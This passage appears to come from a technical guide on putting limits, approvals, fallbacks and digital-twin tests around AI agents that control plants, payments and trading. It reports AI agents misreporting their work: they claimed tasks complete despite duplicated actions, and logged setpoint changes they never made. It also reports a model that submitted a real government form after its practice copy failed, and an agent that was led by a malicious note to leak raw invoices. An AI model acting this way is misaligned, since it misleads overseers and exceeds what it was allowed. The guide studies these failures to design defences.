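Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted trades, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. Other controls checked customers' orders before they entered the faulty program, but nothing compared the orders leaving the program with those that had entered it. As a result, the controls passed 212 reasonable customer orders and missed the millions of orders the program then sent.

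An AI agent's tool server can fail in the same way if it retries or splits requests after the policy engine has approved them. The final check on the total should therefore run at the last point before the bank or exchange, where it counts what the company actually sends.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. During the incident, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function there too and increased the losses. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule.

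### Citigroup in May 2022

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's UK trading company meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field, creating an order worth $444 billion. The two UK regulators that investigated, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, described what happened next in their 2024 notices.

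| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Intended order | $58 million |
| Order the trader created | $444 billion |
| Part that Citigroup's controls blocked | $255 billion |
| Part that went on to a trading algorithm | $189 billion |
| Shares sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

Some of Citigroup's limits were hard blocks, which the trader could not override, and these removed more than half of the order. Other limits only produced warnings. A pop-up listed 711 messages but showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader could dismiss it without scrolling through the rest. No hard block covered the value of the whole basket.

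The blocks stopped 57% of the order, but the company still sold about 24 times as much as the trader had intended. A payment engine could make the same mistake with a batch of invoices. If 300 of 500 payments exceed their caps, the engine should probably hold the other 200 as well, because the same error may have affected them.

The damage could have been much larger, but the algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the rest of the day, so the trader had time to cancel before it had sold 1% of the shares it received. The regulators fined the Citigroup company a combined £61.6 million, partly because its monitoring was too slow to pick up the error.

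An agent may dismiss a warning more readily than a hurried trader, since it can treat the pop-up as another step in the task, so any override should require a login that the agent does not have. A hard limit on the whole order, even one as high as $1 billion, would have stopped the Citigroup basket before any shares were sold.

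## Confirming effects, asking people and falling back

A command that passes every check may still do nothing, take effect late or take effect twice. The agent often can't tell which from the reply, because control software commonly replies when it accepts a command, before the equipment has acted.

### Reading back the result

*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* gives examples from a real sputtering machine, which deposits coatings in layers a few nanometres thick or less. The machine's tools returned as soon as the control software accepted a request. If an interlock then stopped the action, the refusal appeared only in the event log. The software also accepted one wrongly formatted command and discarded it without logging it, so a power supply stayed off while the caller treated it as on.

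The remedy is a second call that reads the state of the equipment. Suppose an agent raises a vessel's setpoint from 65 to 70 °C. The gateway reads the setpoint back from the PLC to confirm that it is now 70. It then checks that the steam valve has opened further, which should take seconds, and later that the temperature is rising. If the setpoint is right but the valve hasn't moved, the command arrived and the equipment failed.

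*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) uses a read-back with three possible results: the action took effect, it did not, or the answer is unknown. The check on an invoice entry compares both the invoice number and the amount, because an interrupted write can leave an entry with missing fields. The "unknown" result is needed because many databases show a new entry only after a delay, and a program that assumes the action failed when the entry isn't visible yet will send the command again.

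A read-back can also be out of date. During one sputtering run, the displayed power reading was stale while the supplies delivered 0 V, so the agent could not detect that the plasma had never formed. A person at the machine saw no discharge and ordered the abort. Each reading should therefore include the time it was taken, and an important action should have a second, independent sensor.

### Repeated and late commands

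If the connection drops after an agent sends a command, the command may have been lost, may have worked while the reply was lost, or may still be on its way. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on simulated services such as billing, email and software deployment, with 25,930 runs across all experiments.

The six strongest models usually checked before trying again. When only the reply was lost, they duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the first request was still in progress, the check found nothing, so the models often sent a second request, and 56% of runs ended with a duplicate. When the network delivered a single request twice, 74% of runs ended with a duplicate, because no error prompted the agent to check. Across the study, agents reported the task as complete in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated something.

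Li proves that checking alone cannot prevent such duplicates unless there is a known limit on how late a request can take effect. An agent that always finishes the job when a request is lost must resend it at some point, and if the original was only delayed past that point, both will take effect. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking cut duplicates to 1% of runs. When it varied from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour still left duplicates in 16% of runs.

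Idempotency keys, which the APEX payment system also uses, work better because the service itself recognizes a repeated request. When Li made keys available for every write, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Among requests that took effect late, none of the 432 retries with the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key when they retried.

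Letting the model choose the key is risky. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) offered models a valid key alongside an extra one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two related models reused the valid key every time. This is another reason for the enforcement point to create the key, as it should for payments.

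Modbus has no such keys, so engineers have to choose commands that are safe to repeat. Setting a motor to 50 has the same result whether the command runs once or twice, but raising it by 20 does not, as one of the models in Hofmann and colleagues' test showed.

Even a command that is safe to repeat can do harm if it arrives late. If an operator has lowered a setpoint to 60 °C, a delayed command to set it to 80 °C will undo that change. The gateway can attach an expiry time and the setpoint value that the command is meant to replace. The last program before the PLC then rejects the command if the time has passed or the current setpoint doesn't match that value.

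### A valid recipe for the wrong mirror

A read-back shows whether the machine carried out a command, but the command itself may be wrong. In the sputtering study, Penkov and colleagues asked an agent to make an X-ray mirror from 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers. The thickness of each pair, called the period, had to be 6.85 nanometres. The agent ran on Claude Opus 5 and later on Claude Fable 5.1, and wrote recipes that set how long the machine deposited each material.

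The control software ran on its own server and enforced the agent's permissions. The agent's key let it upload, start and abort recipes but not operate a valve or power supply directly. The interlocks applied to its recipes just as they did to commands from the operators' panels, and a validator checked each recipe before the machine stored it.

One complete recipe ran on an empty holder because the operator had forgotten to load the glass, and the machine has no sensor to detect it. The next two runs produced mirrors with periods of 8.25 and 8.19 nm, about 20% too long, although the validator had found no fault in the recipe. The laboratory's records gave a carbon deposition rate of 0.040 nm per second, but the actual rate was about 0.053. In 133 seconds the machine deposited roughly 7.0 nm of carbon instead of 5.4 nm.

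The run violated no permissions or interlocks, and a read-back of the shutter would have shown that it opened for the time ordered. X-ray measurements of the finished mirrors revealed the error. The agent used those results to cut the carbon time to 104 seconds, and the next mirror was 2.3% off target, within the 3% limit that the team had set in advance. A second correction reduced the error to 0.8%. A person entered all the measurements in records that the agent could not edit, so it could not improve its score by changing them.

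The team also listed 16 defects in the software and equipment around the agent. Seven were in the control software, its configuration or a site recipe, two were in the bridge that connected the agent to the machine, and seven were in the record-keeping or the software that ran the agent. For example, the validator did not check parameter names, so a wrong name failed only once the recipe was running. Before the chamber runs, Penkov found that every machine configuration had the argon and nitrogen valve labels swapped, so an allowlist entry for the argon valve would have let the agent open the nitrogen valve.

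None of the 16 defects was the agent's, but the list doesn't cover the agent's decisions. For instance, when the machine refused uploads because it was in local mode, the agent kept checking for a change instead of stopping as instructed. The study covers four measured mirrors from one machine, the planned comparison with a human-written recipe did not take place, and nobody tried to break the permissions. Penkov founded and owns the company that sells the control software. His account is more credible because he published 16 defects, several of them in his own product, but an outside team would still have to test whether the permissions withstand an attack.

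### Holding a command for approval

A person can catch some errors that no rule covers. Human approval is most useful for actions that are rare, hard to reverse or dependent on something no sensor measures. Examples include starting a new recipe, paying a new account and changing a PLC's program. Small setpoint changes within a tested range are better left to the policy engine.

Kersting and Benndorf (2026), in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, divide a PLC programming assistant's work into four levels: giving advice, showing code, having it compiled when the engineer asks, and installing it only after the engineer explicitly confirms. They demonstrated the assistant on a small machine that sorts metal discs. A successful compilation shows only that the code is valid, so the engineer still has to work out what the machine will do.

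*OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) specifies a general version of this arrangement for gateways between agents and business software. By default, the gateway stores every write as a draft instead of executing it. The draft records the exact action, its values, its risk level and the rules in force at the time. A person approves it with credentials that the agent does not have. A company can let chosen actions run without review, but only for a limited period.

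Conditions can change while a request waits for approval. Suppose an agent asks to pump 2,000 litres into a tank that is half full. By the time an operator approves the request 20 minutes later, another pump may have filled the tank to 90%. OpenPort's gateway can optionally record a fingerprint of the relevant conditions with the draft request and compute it again just before execution. If the two fingerprints differ, the gateway refuses to execute the request, and a person has to approve a new one.

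This works well for an invoice, whose status rarely changes. In a plant, the readings change constantly, so an exact match would cancel every approval within seconds. Engineers would have to use broader conditions, such as a tank level below 60% and a pump in automatic mode. Zhu and colleagues' evaluation of the core specification does not include this option.

The gateway also writes the log and links each execution to exactly one draft. The agent cannot read the log and should not be able to write to it. At the Korean plant, agents reported setpoint changes they had never made, so a log based on their messages would have been false.

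### What the approver needs to see

An approval prompt usually shows only the next action, which may look harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name are fine, and only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the violation.

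The team gave 80 volunteers 12 decisions each, half of them on unsafe requests, with one of four displays:

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact action and its values | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

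Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The gap between the last two rows could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 20 points better to 4 points worse. The last display used facts from a recorder outside the agent to show that the attachment contained raw invoice rows, and it pointed to the events that proved it. In a separate test, the monitor behind the display detected 89% of violations, so in practice some requests would reach the approver with a consequence missing.

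A plant's approval request could show that a temperature change would leave the temperature 3 °C from the alarm limit, that the agent has made two similar changes since 8:00, and that an operator lowered the same setpoint yesterday. The gateway should get all of this from the plant server, because an approver who reads only the agent's explanation can judge only whether it sounds reasonable.

Approval also takes time. At 33 seconds each, 60 requests an hour would occupy one person for 33 minutes of every hour. A robot about to hit someone cannot wait at all. If a reactor will reach its trip point in four minutes, the operator has to notice the request, understand it and answer early enough for the cooling to work. Engineers must decide beforehand what happens if nobody answers. A payment request can lapse, but a cooling request needs a default action that the engineers have already approved.

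### How often people catch a bad request

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers and showed each one a single clearly dangerous command during a coding session. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

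Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The company had a stake in that comparison because it was about to make the reviewer the default. Testers working on somebody else's code may also be less careful than owners. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

People did better in a study of everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve or block each action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far. They had plain-language descriptions and only 18 decisions to make, so they had little time to tire.

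Another group in Yan's study first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and picked "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about an action outside its task, they approved it in 133 of 199 cases. This group blocked only about 40% of out-of-task actions. A policy that escalates every difficult case to a person leaves that person with an equally difficult decision.

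Reports from ordinary use support this. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents with agents and files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make the action's effect clear; some incidents involved both. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when short of time.

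A related problem affects people who watch an automated process without having to approve anything. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes automation complacency, which means expecting a system to work without knowing whether it will. As automation becomes more reliable, people tend to pay less attention to the situation and become less likely to take over when they should. Operators may therefore be badly prepared if an agent fails after running a plant well for a year.

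The layer-of-protection calculation described earlier uses a failure rate of about one in ten for an operator's response to an alarm. In the three experiments, approvers let through between 24% and 86% of the bad requests. None of the participants was a trained control-room operator, and trained operators might do better. But until a plant has measured how well its own staff catch an agent's bad requests, it has no basis for assuming that they would miss only one in ten.

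There are still good reasons to keep people involved. In the sputtering study, a person noticed the missing plasma when the software's reading was wrong, although a person also forgot the glass. In Li's tests, agents that couldn't check an uncertain write usually asked a simulated operator, who could look up what had happened. Those writes had fewer duplicates (13%) than writes the agents could check themselves (about 30%). CISA and its partners say that taking part in decisions keeps operators in practice for emergencies. They advise training staff to verify an AI's output with other instruments or their own senses, for example by feeling for vibration.

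People are more useful when they review fewer and larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans were probably turned down for their quality, but the rejections at least suggest that people had read them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also recommends rotating reviewers, having them regularly do the work without AI, and avoiding reviewers who benefit from an approval or have output targets. For example, a supervisor whose bonus depends on throughput is a poor choice to approve an agent's request to run a reactor hotter.

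### When refusing a command is dangerous

Blocking a cooling command can be dangerous, and so can refusing a step halfway through a sequence. Suppose an agent opens the inlet valve of a tank and then asks to open the outlet, which is not on its allowlist. The engine follows its rules and refuses, so the tank overflows. To prevent this, the engine can check the whole sequence before allowing the first step. Permission to open a valve should also include permission to close it.

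*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, has separate rules for ordinary and emergency actions. The system refuses an ordinary action if a signature is invalid, the state information is old or the checking program fails. A few emergency actions are approved in advance, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position or calling a person. Each has its own narrow conditions, because an action like releasing a grip is safe only if nothing heavy will fall.

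### Holding, handing back and stopping

A plant has three main ways to continue without the agent. The mildest is to hold the last accepted value, which suits a short loss of communication while the process is steady. The hold needs a time limit based on how fast conditions can change. If a temperature can rise by 2 °C a minute and the alarm is 6 °C away, holding the cooling valve still for three minutes could use up the whole margin. A one-minute limit would leave time to try another response.

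If the gap lasts longer, the plant can return to conventional control. This takes some care when the agent has been moving a valve directly, as some reinforcement-learning controllers do. A controller that adds up past errors may take over with an outdated sum. Its formula might be:

valve opening (%) = 3 × (setpoint − temperature) + stored sum

Suppose the setpoint is 80 °C, the temperature is 76 °C and the agent has left the steam valve 62% open. If the idle controller's stored sum is 23, it calculates an opening of 12 + 23 = 35%, and the valve jumps to 35% when the controller takes over. To avoid the jump, engineers use a technique called bumpless transfer, in which the software first sets the stored sum to 50 so that the controller also starts at 62% and adjusts the valve gradually from there.

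An agent that only writes setpoints leaves the PLC in control of the valve, so the handover is simpler. But the agent's last setpoint may be the problem. The software can check that the operator's baseline is still safe, then return to it in steps, at a rate the process can follow.

The third option is to move to a safe state, which often means stopping. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), a robot with no permitted action left first stops, then tries to reverse to its last good position, then tries to make a new plan, and finally asks a person to steer it. This order assumes that engineers have verified that braking is safe in every state the robot may reach. *Physical AI* (2026) explains that this assumption can fail when an arm is holding a heavy load or a machine needs to keep moving to stay balanced. Such a robot has to secure the load or reach a stable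 position before it stops.

A separate survey with the same main title, *Physical AI* (2026), gives the example of a robot carrying a mug. Even to put the mug down, the robot needs a suitable surface and a clear path to it. It must then check that the mug is stable and the area is clear before it tries the task again.

A stop command may also do less than its name suggests. When the sputtering machine paused after a fault, it did not close any valves or stop the gas, because nobody had defined what a pause should do. A full abort took about 30 seconds, and an open dialog box could stall it until someone closed the box. Plant operators should therefore test and time their fallbacks on the real equipment.

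### Signals that trigger each fallback

The choice of fallback should follow from signals that the engineers have agreed on in advance:

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| One late reading or reply while the process is steady | Hold the last value, with a time limit |
| The agent stops sending its regular "still running" message | Return to conventional control |
| The read-back does not match the command | Return to conventional control |
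| The engine refuses several commands in a row | Return to conventional control and tell an operator |
| A sensor freezes, or two sensors disagree | Return to conventional control if it can manage without the faulty reading; otherwise move to a safe state |
| The process keeps approaching a limit under conventional control | Move to a safe state |

None of these signals relies on the agent's assessment of its own performance. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) describes systems that keep running and stay confident while acting on false information about their surroundings. The regular message, often called a heartbeat, shows only that the agent's program is running. *PhyAgentOS* (2026), which describes software for running robots, therefore combines heartbeat monitoring with limits and emergency stops on the robot itself. If all of these fail, a plant still has its certified shutdown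 system.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* recommends reporting how often each fallback occurs, because a robot that avoids collisions by constantly stopping is of little use. A rising count is also an early warning. If a plant that used to return to conventional control twice a month starts doing so twice a day, something has changed, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

When a fallback begins, the gateway should withdraw the agent's write access and cancel its pending commands and approvals. Otherwise a delayed command could reach the PLC after the operator has taken over. The agent should get its access back only when there is evidence that the original fault is fixed. It should then make a new plan from fresh readings, because its earlier one may no longer suit the plant.

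## Testing agents and their limits in a digital twin

Engineers can first run an agent, its policy engine and its fallbacks against a simulated plant, where no real equipment can overheat. What they learn depends on how closely the simulation matches the plant and on which parts of the setup are real.

### Four kinds of simulation

A general simulator models a type of equipment, such as a distillation column of typical size. A digital twin models one particular column and uses that column's data to stay matched to it. The definition in the National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) also requires the model's predictions to inform decisions about the plant. Some researchers call a model that only receives data a "digital shadow", a term unrelated to shadow mode.

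During a test, engineers should cut the link from the twin to the plant. In one of the Anthropic cases described earlier, a model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed. An agent under test should therefore have no credentials for the real plant and no network route to it.

An emulator runs the control program on an ordinary computer in place of the PLC. It can reveal faulty logic or a wrong variable name, but it often misses timing faults. *Full Virtualization of Renault's Engine Management Software and Application to System Development* (2018) describes an emulated car engine controller that behaves as if it had unlimited computing speed. A task scheduled every 10 ms always runs on time in that emulator, even if the real controller needs 12 ms to finish it. That emulator also leaves out the drivers that connect the controller to the car's networks.

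Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects a real controller to a simulated plant. In *iFAN Ecosystem* (2026), a full simulator of a nuclear power plant sends levels, flows and pump speeds to a real PLC, which controls functions such as the water level in a steam generator. The test therefore includes the real device's faults and network behaviour, but it costs more than an all-software test. *Real-Time Simulation in Real-Time Systems* (2019) cites an electric motor project in which an all-software setup cost about a sixtieth as much.

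| Setup | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| General simulator | Whether the agent can run this type of plant | The particular plant's wear, layout and limits |
| Digital twin | How this plant is likely to respond | Faults and conditions that the model leaves out |
| Emulated controller | Errors in control logic and commands | Real processing time and hardware drivers |
| Hardware in the loop | Timing, network and device faults | Physical effects missing from the simulated plant |

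*Online Simulation at Machine Level* (2024) notes that emulated and hardware-in-the-loop setups usually reproduce a machine's logic with only a rough physical model. Using a real controller does not make the simulated physics more accurate. CISA and its partners recommend starting with simple, fast tests on dedicated equipment, then adding realism, including hardware in the loop, before any test in production.

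### A test campaign

A test campaign should try to make both the agent and its checks fail. For a heated vessel, it could include these cases:

| Condition | Example | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Raise the temperature from 65 to 75 °C | The agent succeeds, and the engine refuses nothing it should allow |
| Rare fault | The cooling valve sticks almost closed | The agent cuts the feed, or the fallback takes over |
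| False sensor reading | The temperature reading freezes at 70 °C while the vessel heats up | A second sensor exposes the fault, and the agent loses control |
| Delayed command | A setpoint of 80 °C arrives after an operator has chosen 60 °C | The gateway rejects the old command |
| Out-of-range request | A request for 800 °C, or for a setpoint that is not on the allowlist | The engine refuses it |

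A script should send the out-of-range requests. A capable agent might never make them, which would leave some of the engine's rules untested, as happened in the Korean air-handling trial. The script can test each limit just below, at and just above its value. It can also send two requests at once, repeat a small step until the total is too large, and crash the engine halfway through a decision.

Engineers can check the scoring in the same way, by planting violations that it must detect. In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used 542 targeted counterexamples to help validate a benchmark for AI-written PLC programs. The benchmark runs each program against a simulated plant and reports task success and safety violations separately. A combined score could hide the fact that a program finished its task by breaking a safety condition.

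The campaign must also confirm that each fault occurred. In *Alpha*, Joy (2026) tested a simulated robot arm with delayed sensor data, a slipping grip, unreachable targets and corrupted plans. Joy set the sensor delay as high as 1.5 s, but the simulator had only 0.5 s of history to replay. All three severity levels therefore produced the same 0.5 s delay, and the test provided no evidence about longer delays.

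Joy's comparison with a simple scripted planner helps find the cause of a failure. Leaving aside the corrupted plans, the language model and the script succeeded in the same 33 of 60 runs. The other 27 failed because of the grip and the arm's reach, so a better language model would probably not have helped. The software rejected the language model's corrupted plans before they reached the arm, so the robot was safe in those runs but completed none of its tasks.

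### Checking each action before it runs

Once the agent is live, the plant can also use the twin to check individual actions. The software copies the plant's current state into the twin, applies the proposed action and simulates, for example, the next half hour. Ordinary code then tests the predicted temperatures and levels against the limits. If the action fails this test, the agent receives the reason and can try again.

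A simulation can find problems that a range check would miss, such as a permitted setpoint that would make a tank overflow 20 minutes later. But it covers only a fixed period ahead, which is why Rosenthal's distillation check missed the slow drift in the targets.

Gill, Vyas and colleagues built such a check for a unit that mixes liquids from three tanks in a fourth (*Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants*, 2025). When a pipe clogged, the correct response was to increase the pump's power. GPT-4o got all 15 expected actions right when given a plain-text description of the plant, and 12 with the simulation code instead.

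The paper describes a safety system that takes over if the agent cannot find a valid action, but the published algorithm has no such fallback. Once the agent runs out of attempts, the algorithm sends the rejected action to the plant. Tests should therefore include a case in which every proposed action is rejected.

*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) applied a similar loop to two small laboratory heaters, one cooled by a fan. The agent had to keep their average temperature at a target. After a fixed number of attempts, this system also applied the best action available, even if it had not passed.

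*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) tests a later system from the same research groups on eight faults, five in the mixing unit and three in a chemical reactor. In the reactor tests, a conventional fallback takes over after five failed corrections. When the reactor's cooling valve stuck almost closed, GPT-4.1-mini found an acceptable response in all ten runs, usually after about two corrections. GPT-4o-mini found one in only four runs.

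| Experiment | What ran on real equipment | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Gill and colleagues, mixing unit | Nothing; the "plant" was also a simulation | 12 to 15 of 15 expected actions correct |
| Vyas and Mercangöz, two heaters | GPT-3.5 and a conventional controller | Average error of 1.03 °C for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 °C for the conventional controller |
| Vyas and colleagues, mixing unit and reactor | Nothing | GPT-4.1-mini handled 78 of 80 faulty runs, and GPT-4o-mini 64 |

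All these models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents. The lack of real equipment is a more lasting weakness, because when the plant is also simulated, the experiment cannot measure how often the twin would approve an action that fails in reality.

The heater experiment allows a rare comparison between a twin and the real equipment. In the twin, the average error was 0.21 °C for the conventional controller and 0.62 °C for GPT-3.5. The twin ranked the two correctly but understated both errors. It also exaggerated the relative difference between them, since GPT-3.5's error was about three times the conventional controller's in the twin but only 35% larger on the real heaters.

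Part of the difference arose because the team paused the simulated heaters while the language model generated its answer. The real heaters stayed on, so the temperatures had changed by the time the answer arrived, and the system needed more corrections. A decision took 34 s on average with the real heaters and 12 s with the twin. A twin used for testing should keep running while the agent generates its answer.

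The language model also made poor forecasts when it calculated temperatures itself. In one example, its error grew from 0.09 °C after 3 s to 3.3 °C after 30 s because it ignored heat losses or took one large step where the calculation needed many small ones. A program that solves the equations should make the forecast instead.

### Comparing the twin with plant data

To validate a twin, engineers compare its predictions with measurements they did not use to build or adjust it. They start the twin from the plant's recorded state, give it the recorded setpoints and feed rates, and let it run. If the check will forecast 30 minutes ahead, the twin must run for 30 minutes without correction. A twin corrected with new readings every minute may look accurate even if its predictions would soon be wrong without them.

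Suppose engineers do this for 200 past heating runs and compare the highest temperatures:

| Measured peak compared with the prediction | Runs |
|---|---|
| More than 2 °C lower | 5 |
| Within 2 °C | 190 |
| More than 2 °C higher | 5 |

The last five runs matter most for safety because the vessel got more than 2 °C hotter than the twin predicted. An average error would not show these large errors.

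The comparison also depends on the plant's sensors. If a temperature sensor always reads 1 °C too low, a twin adjusted to match it will be wrong by the same amount, so comparing the two won't reveal the error. Engineers need a separately calibrated instrument to find it.

A twin is least reliable in conditions that its data do not cover. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which simulators were built from 10,000 rows of recordings of a walking robot that never fell in the data. The simulators accurately predicted recordings they had not seen. Control policies trained in the single-network simulators led to falls in at most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes. Outside those simulators, the same policies led to falls in all 80 test episodes.

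Plant data also contain few examples of dangerous conditions, because operators try hard to avoid them. A twin based on the laws of heat and flow usually models these conditions better than one learned only from data, but it can still leave out a side reaction that starts at a higher temperature. The National Academies list validation outside the range of past data among the areas that need more research.

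A plant can make the check refuse any action that takes the twin outside its validated range. This is sensible in normal operation, but during a fault the plant may already be outside that range. Vyas and colleagues note that a twin can test responses only to faults that somebody has modelled. Their check also needs a diagnosis of the fault as input, so a wrong diagnosis would make it simulate the wrong fault. In either case, the plant needs a fallback that does not depend on the twin.

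Validation has to continue after the agent goes live, because pipes foul and technicians replace parts. In *From IT Security to Reality Risk*, Addington (2026) proposes measuring the gap between each prediction and the actual outcome. If the gap exceeds one threshold, a person must approve an updated model, and a large gap after an action triggers a safety stop. Addington tested the wider approach only in a toy supply-chain simulation and on public sensor data, so a plant would have to set its thresholds from its own records.

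### Turning the error into a margin

The known error of a twin should tighten the limit that it checks:

highest predicted peak allowed = limit − allowance for error

If the limit is 80 °C and the twin is usually within 2 °C, the check should approve only actions with a predicted peak of 78 °C or less. A prediction of 79 °C fails because the real temperature could reach 81 °C. If the sensor may also read 1 °C too low, the highest acceptable prediction falls to 77 °C.

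A 2 °C margin still leaves some risk. In the example above, the vessel exceeded the prediction by more than that in 5 of 200 runs, or 2.5%. If an agent made ten changes a day with a predicted peak of exactly 78 °C, the vessel would pass 80 °C about once every four days.

Engineers can widen the margin, but they may not have enough data to choose it well. They would need about 3,000 independent comparisons with no error larger than the margin to show with 95% confidence that such errors occur less than once in 1,000 runs. The 80 °C limit should therefore lie below the alarm and the trip point, and the software should keep monitoring the real temperature after it approves an action. If the vessel heats faster than predicted, the fallback can then begin before it reaches 80 °C.

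The allowance should also grow as the forecast gets longer and as conditions differ more from past ones. Vyas and colleagues suggest interval bounds, which give a range of possible outcomes instead of a single prediction. The check then approves an action only if the whole range stays within the limit.

### When an agent exploits the twin's errors

An agent may also exploit the twin's errors. Suppose the twin overestimates how quickly a vessel loses heat. A fast heating schedule peaks at a safe 77 °C in the twin but an unsafe 83 °C in the plant, while a slower one is safe in both. An agent rewarded for speed will choose the fast schedule because it appears safe in the twin.

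*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines this kind of exploitation as a reversal in which the model's errors make the worse of two policies look better. The risk is greatest for reinforcement-learning controllers, which may try millions of actions in a simulator. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that a powerful optimizer will inevitably find even tiny inaccuracies. In the robot study, the policies that failed had moved 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than the original researchers' policy.

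A language model that was never trained in the twin can cause a milder version of the problem by trying again after each refusal. If each unsafe proposal has a 2.5% chance of passing because of an error in the twin, and the errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one of five different proposals passes is about 12%. Engineers can accidentally do the same thing by rewriting the agent's instructions until it passes a fixed set of tests. They should reserve some scenarios, and preferably a second simulator, for the final test.

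Exploitation does not always occur. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between predicted and actual scores on a task where a controller swings up a jointed pendulum. The paper suggests that short forecasts and replanning at every step helped. That was one simple task, but the same approach should help in a plant, because new measurements correct the forecast before its errors grow.

Adding more models does not necessarily solve the problem. The robot researchers rebuilt their simulator with five prediction branches trained on the same data, which still contained no recordings of a fall. One resulting policy stood still and never fell, and another fell in every episode.

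### What a pass establishes

The case for starting in simulation is strong. An agent that overheats a simulated reactor injures nobody, and engineers can repeat the same hour with a different limit or without the agent. In one night, they can also run a thousand simulations of a fault that might occur in the plant once in 20 years. Some of these tests would be too dangerous to run on real equipment. Even the harmless laboratory heaters were hard to study, because room conditions and starting temperatures kept changing.

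A failure in the twin is valuable evidence, provided the twin is realistic enough. If the engine accepts a request for 800 °C in the twin, it will accept the same request in the plant. A pass is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the agent and its checks handled the chosen faults in the modelled plant, with the timing and sensor errors the engineers included. It does not give the accident rate in the real plant, which also depends on faults nobody modelled and on how often each fault occurs.

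The tests may also miss the same hazards as the limits if the engineers based both on the same hazard study. An outside team that designs its own faults to simulate could find some of these hazards, and tests on live inputs can find others.

### Sandboxes and market replay

Payment companies offer sandboxes, which are test versions of their services that accept the same requests but move no money. Engineers can use a sandbox to test the caps described earlier by sending two payments at once, dropping the reply to a payment, splitting an invoice into five parts or confusing cents with dollars. They can then compare the final balance with the one the rules should have produced.

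A sandbox is less useful for judging whether a payment is sensible. It contains convincing false invoices only if somebody writes them, and its simulated bank may instantly approve a payment that a real bank would hold for a day. The sandbox's limits or fraud checks may also differ from those of the live system, so the company has to test the version installed there too. Even a perfect test of Knight Capital's new code would not have revealed that one server was still running the old code.

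Market replay feeds a trading agent recorded prices and orders as if they were live. Engineers can replay a market crash or a sudden halt in trading and check whether the agent stays within its limits. But the recorded market does not react to the agent's orders.

Suppose an agent wants to buy 5,000 shares, and the recording shows these offers:

| Price | Shares for sale |
|---|---|
| $10.00 | 1,000 |
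| $10.05 | 2,000 |
| $10.10 | 2,000 |

A crude replay fills the whole order at $10.00, for $50,000. A better one fills it from each offer in turn, for $50,300. Both then return to the recording, in which nobody bought those shares. If the recording still shows 1,000 shares at $10.00 a minute later, the agent can buy them again. In a real market, sellers might have raised their prices or withdrawn their offers after the first purchase.

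The error grows with the size of the agent's orders, so replay is most reliable for an agent that trades very little compared with the rest of the market. Engineers can add simulated traders that react to the agent, but the results then depend on how those traders behave. An agent tuned against them may learn to exploit patterns in their behavior, much as a controller exploits a faulty twin. A profitable replay is therefore a poor reason to raise a trading limit. Replay is better for testing the limits themselves. For example, engineers can deliberately submit a mistaken order like Citigroup's $444 billion one, which the first check should block.

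## Shadow mode and the steps to autonomy

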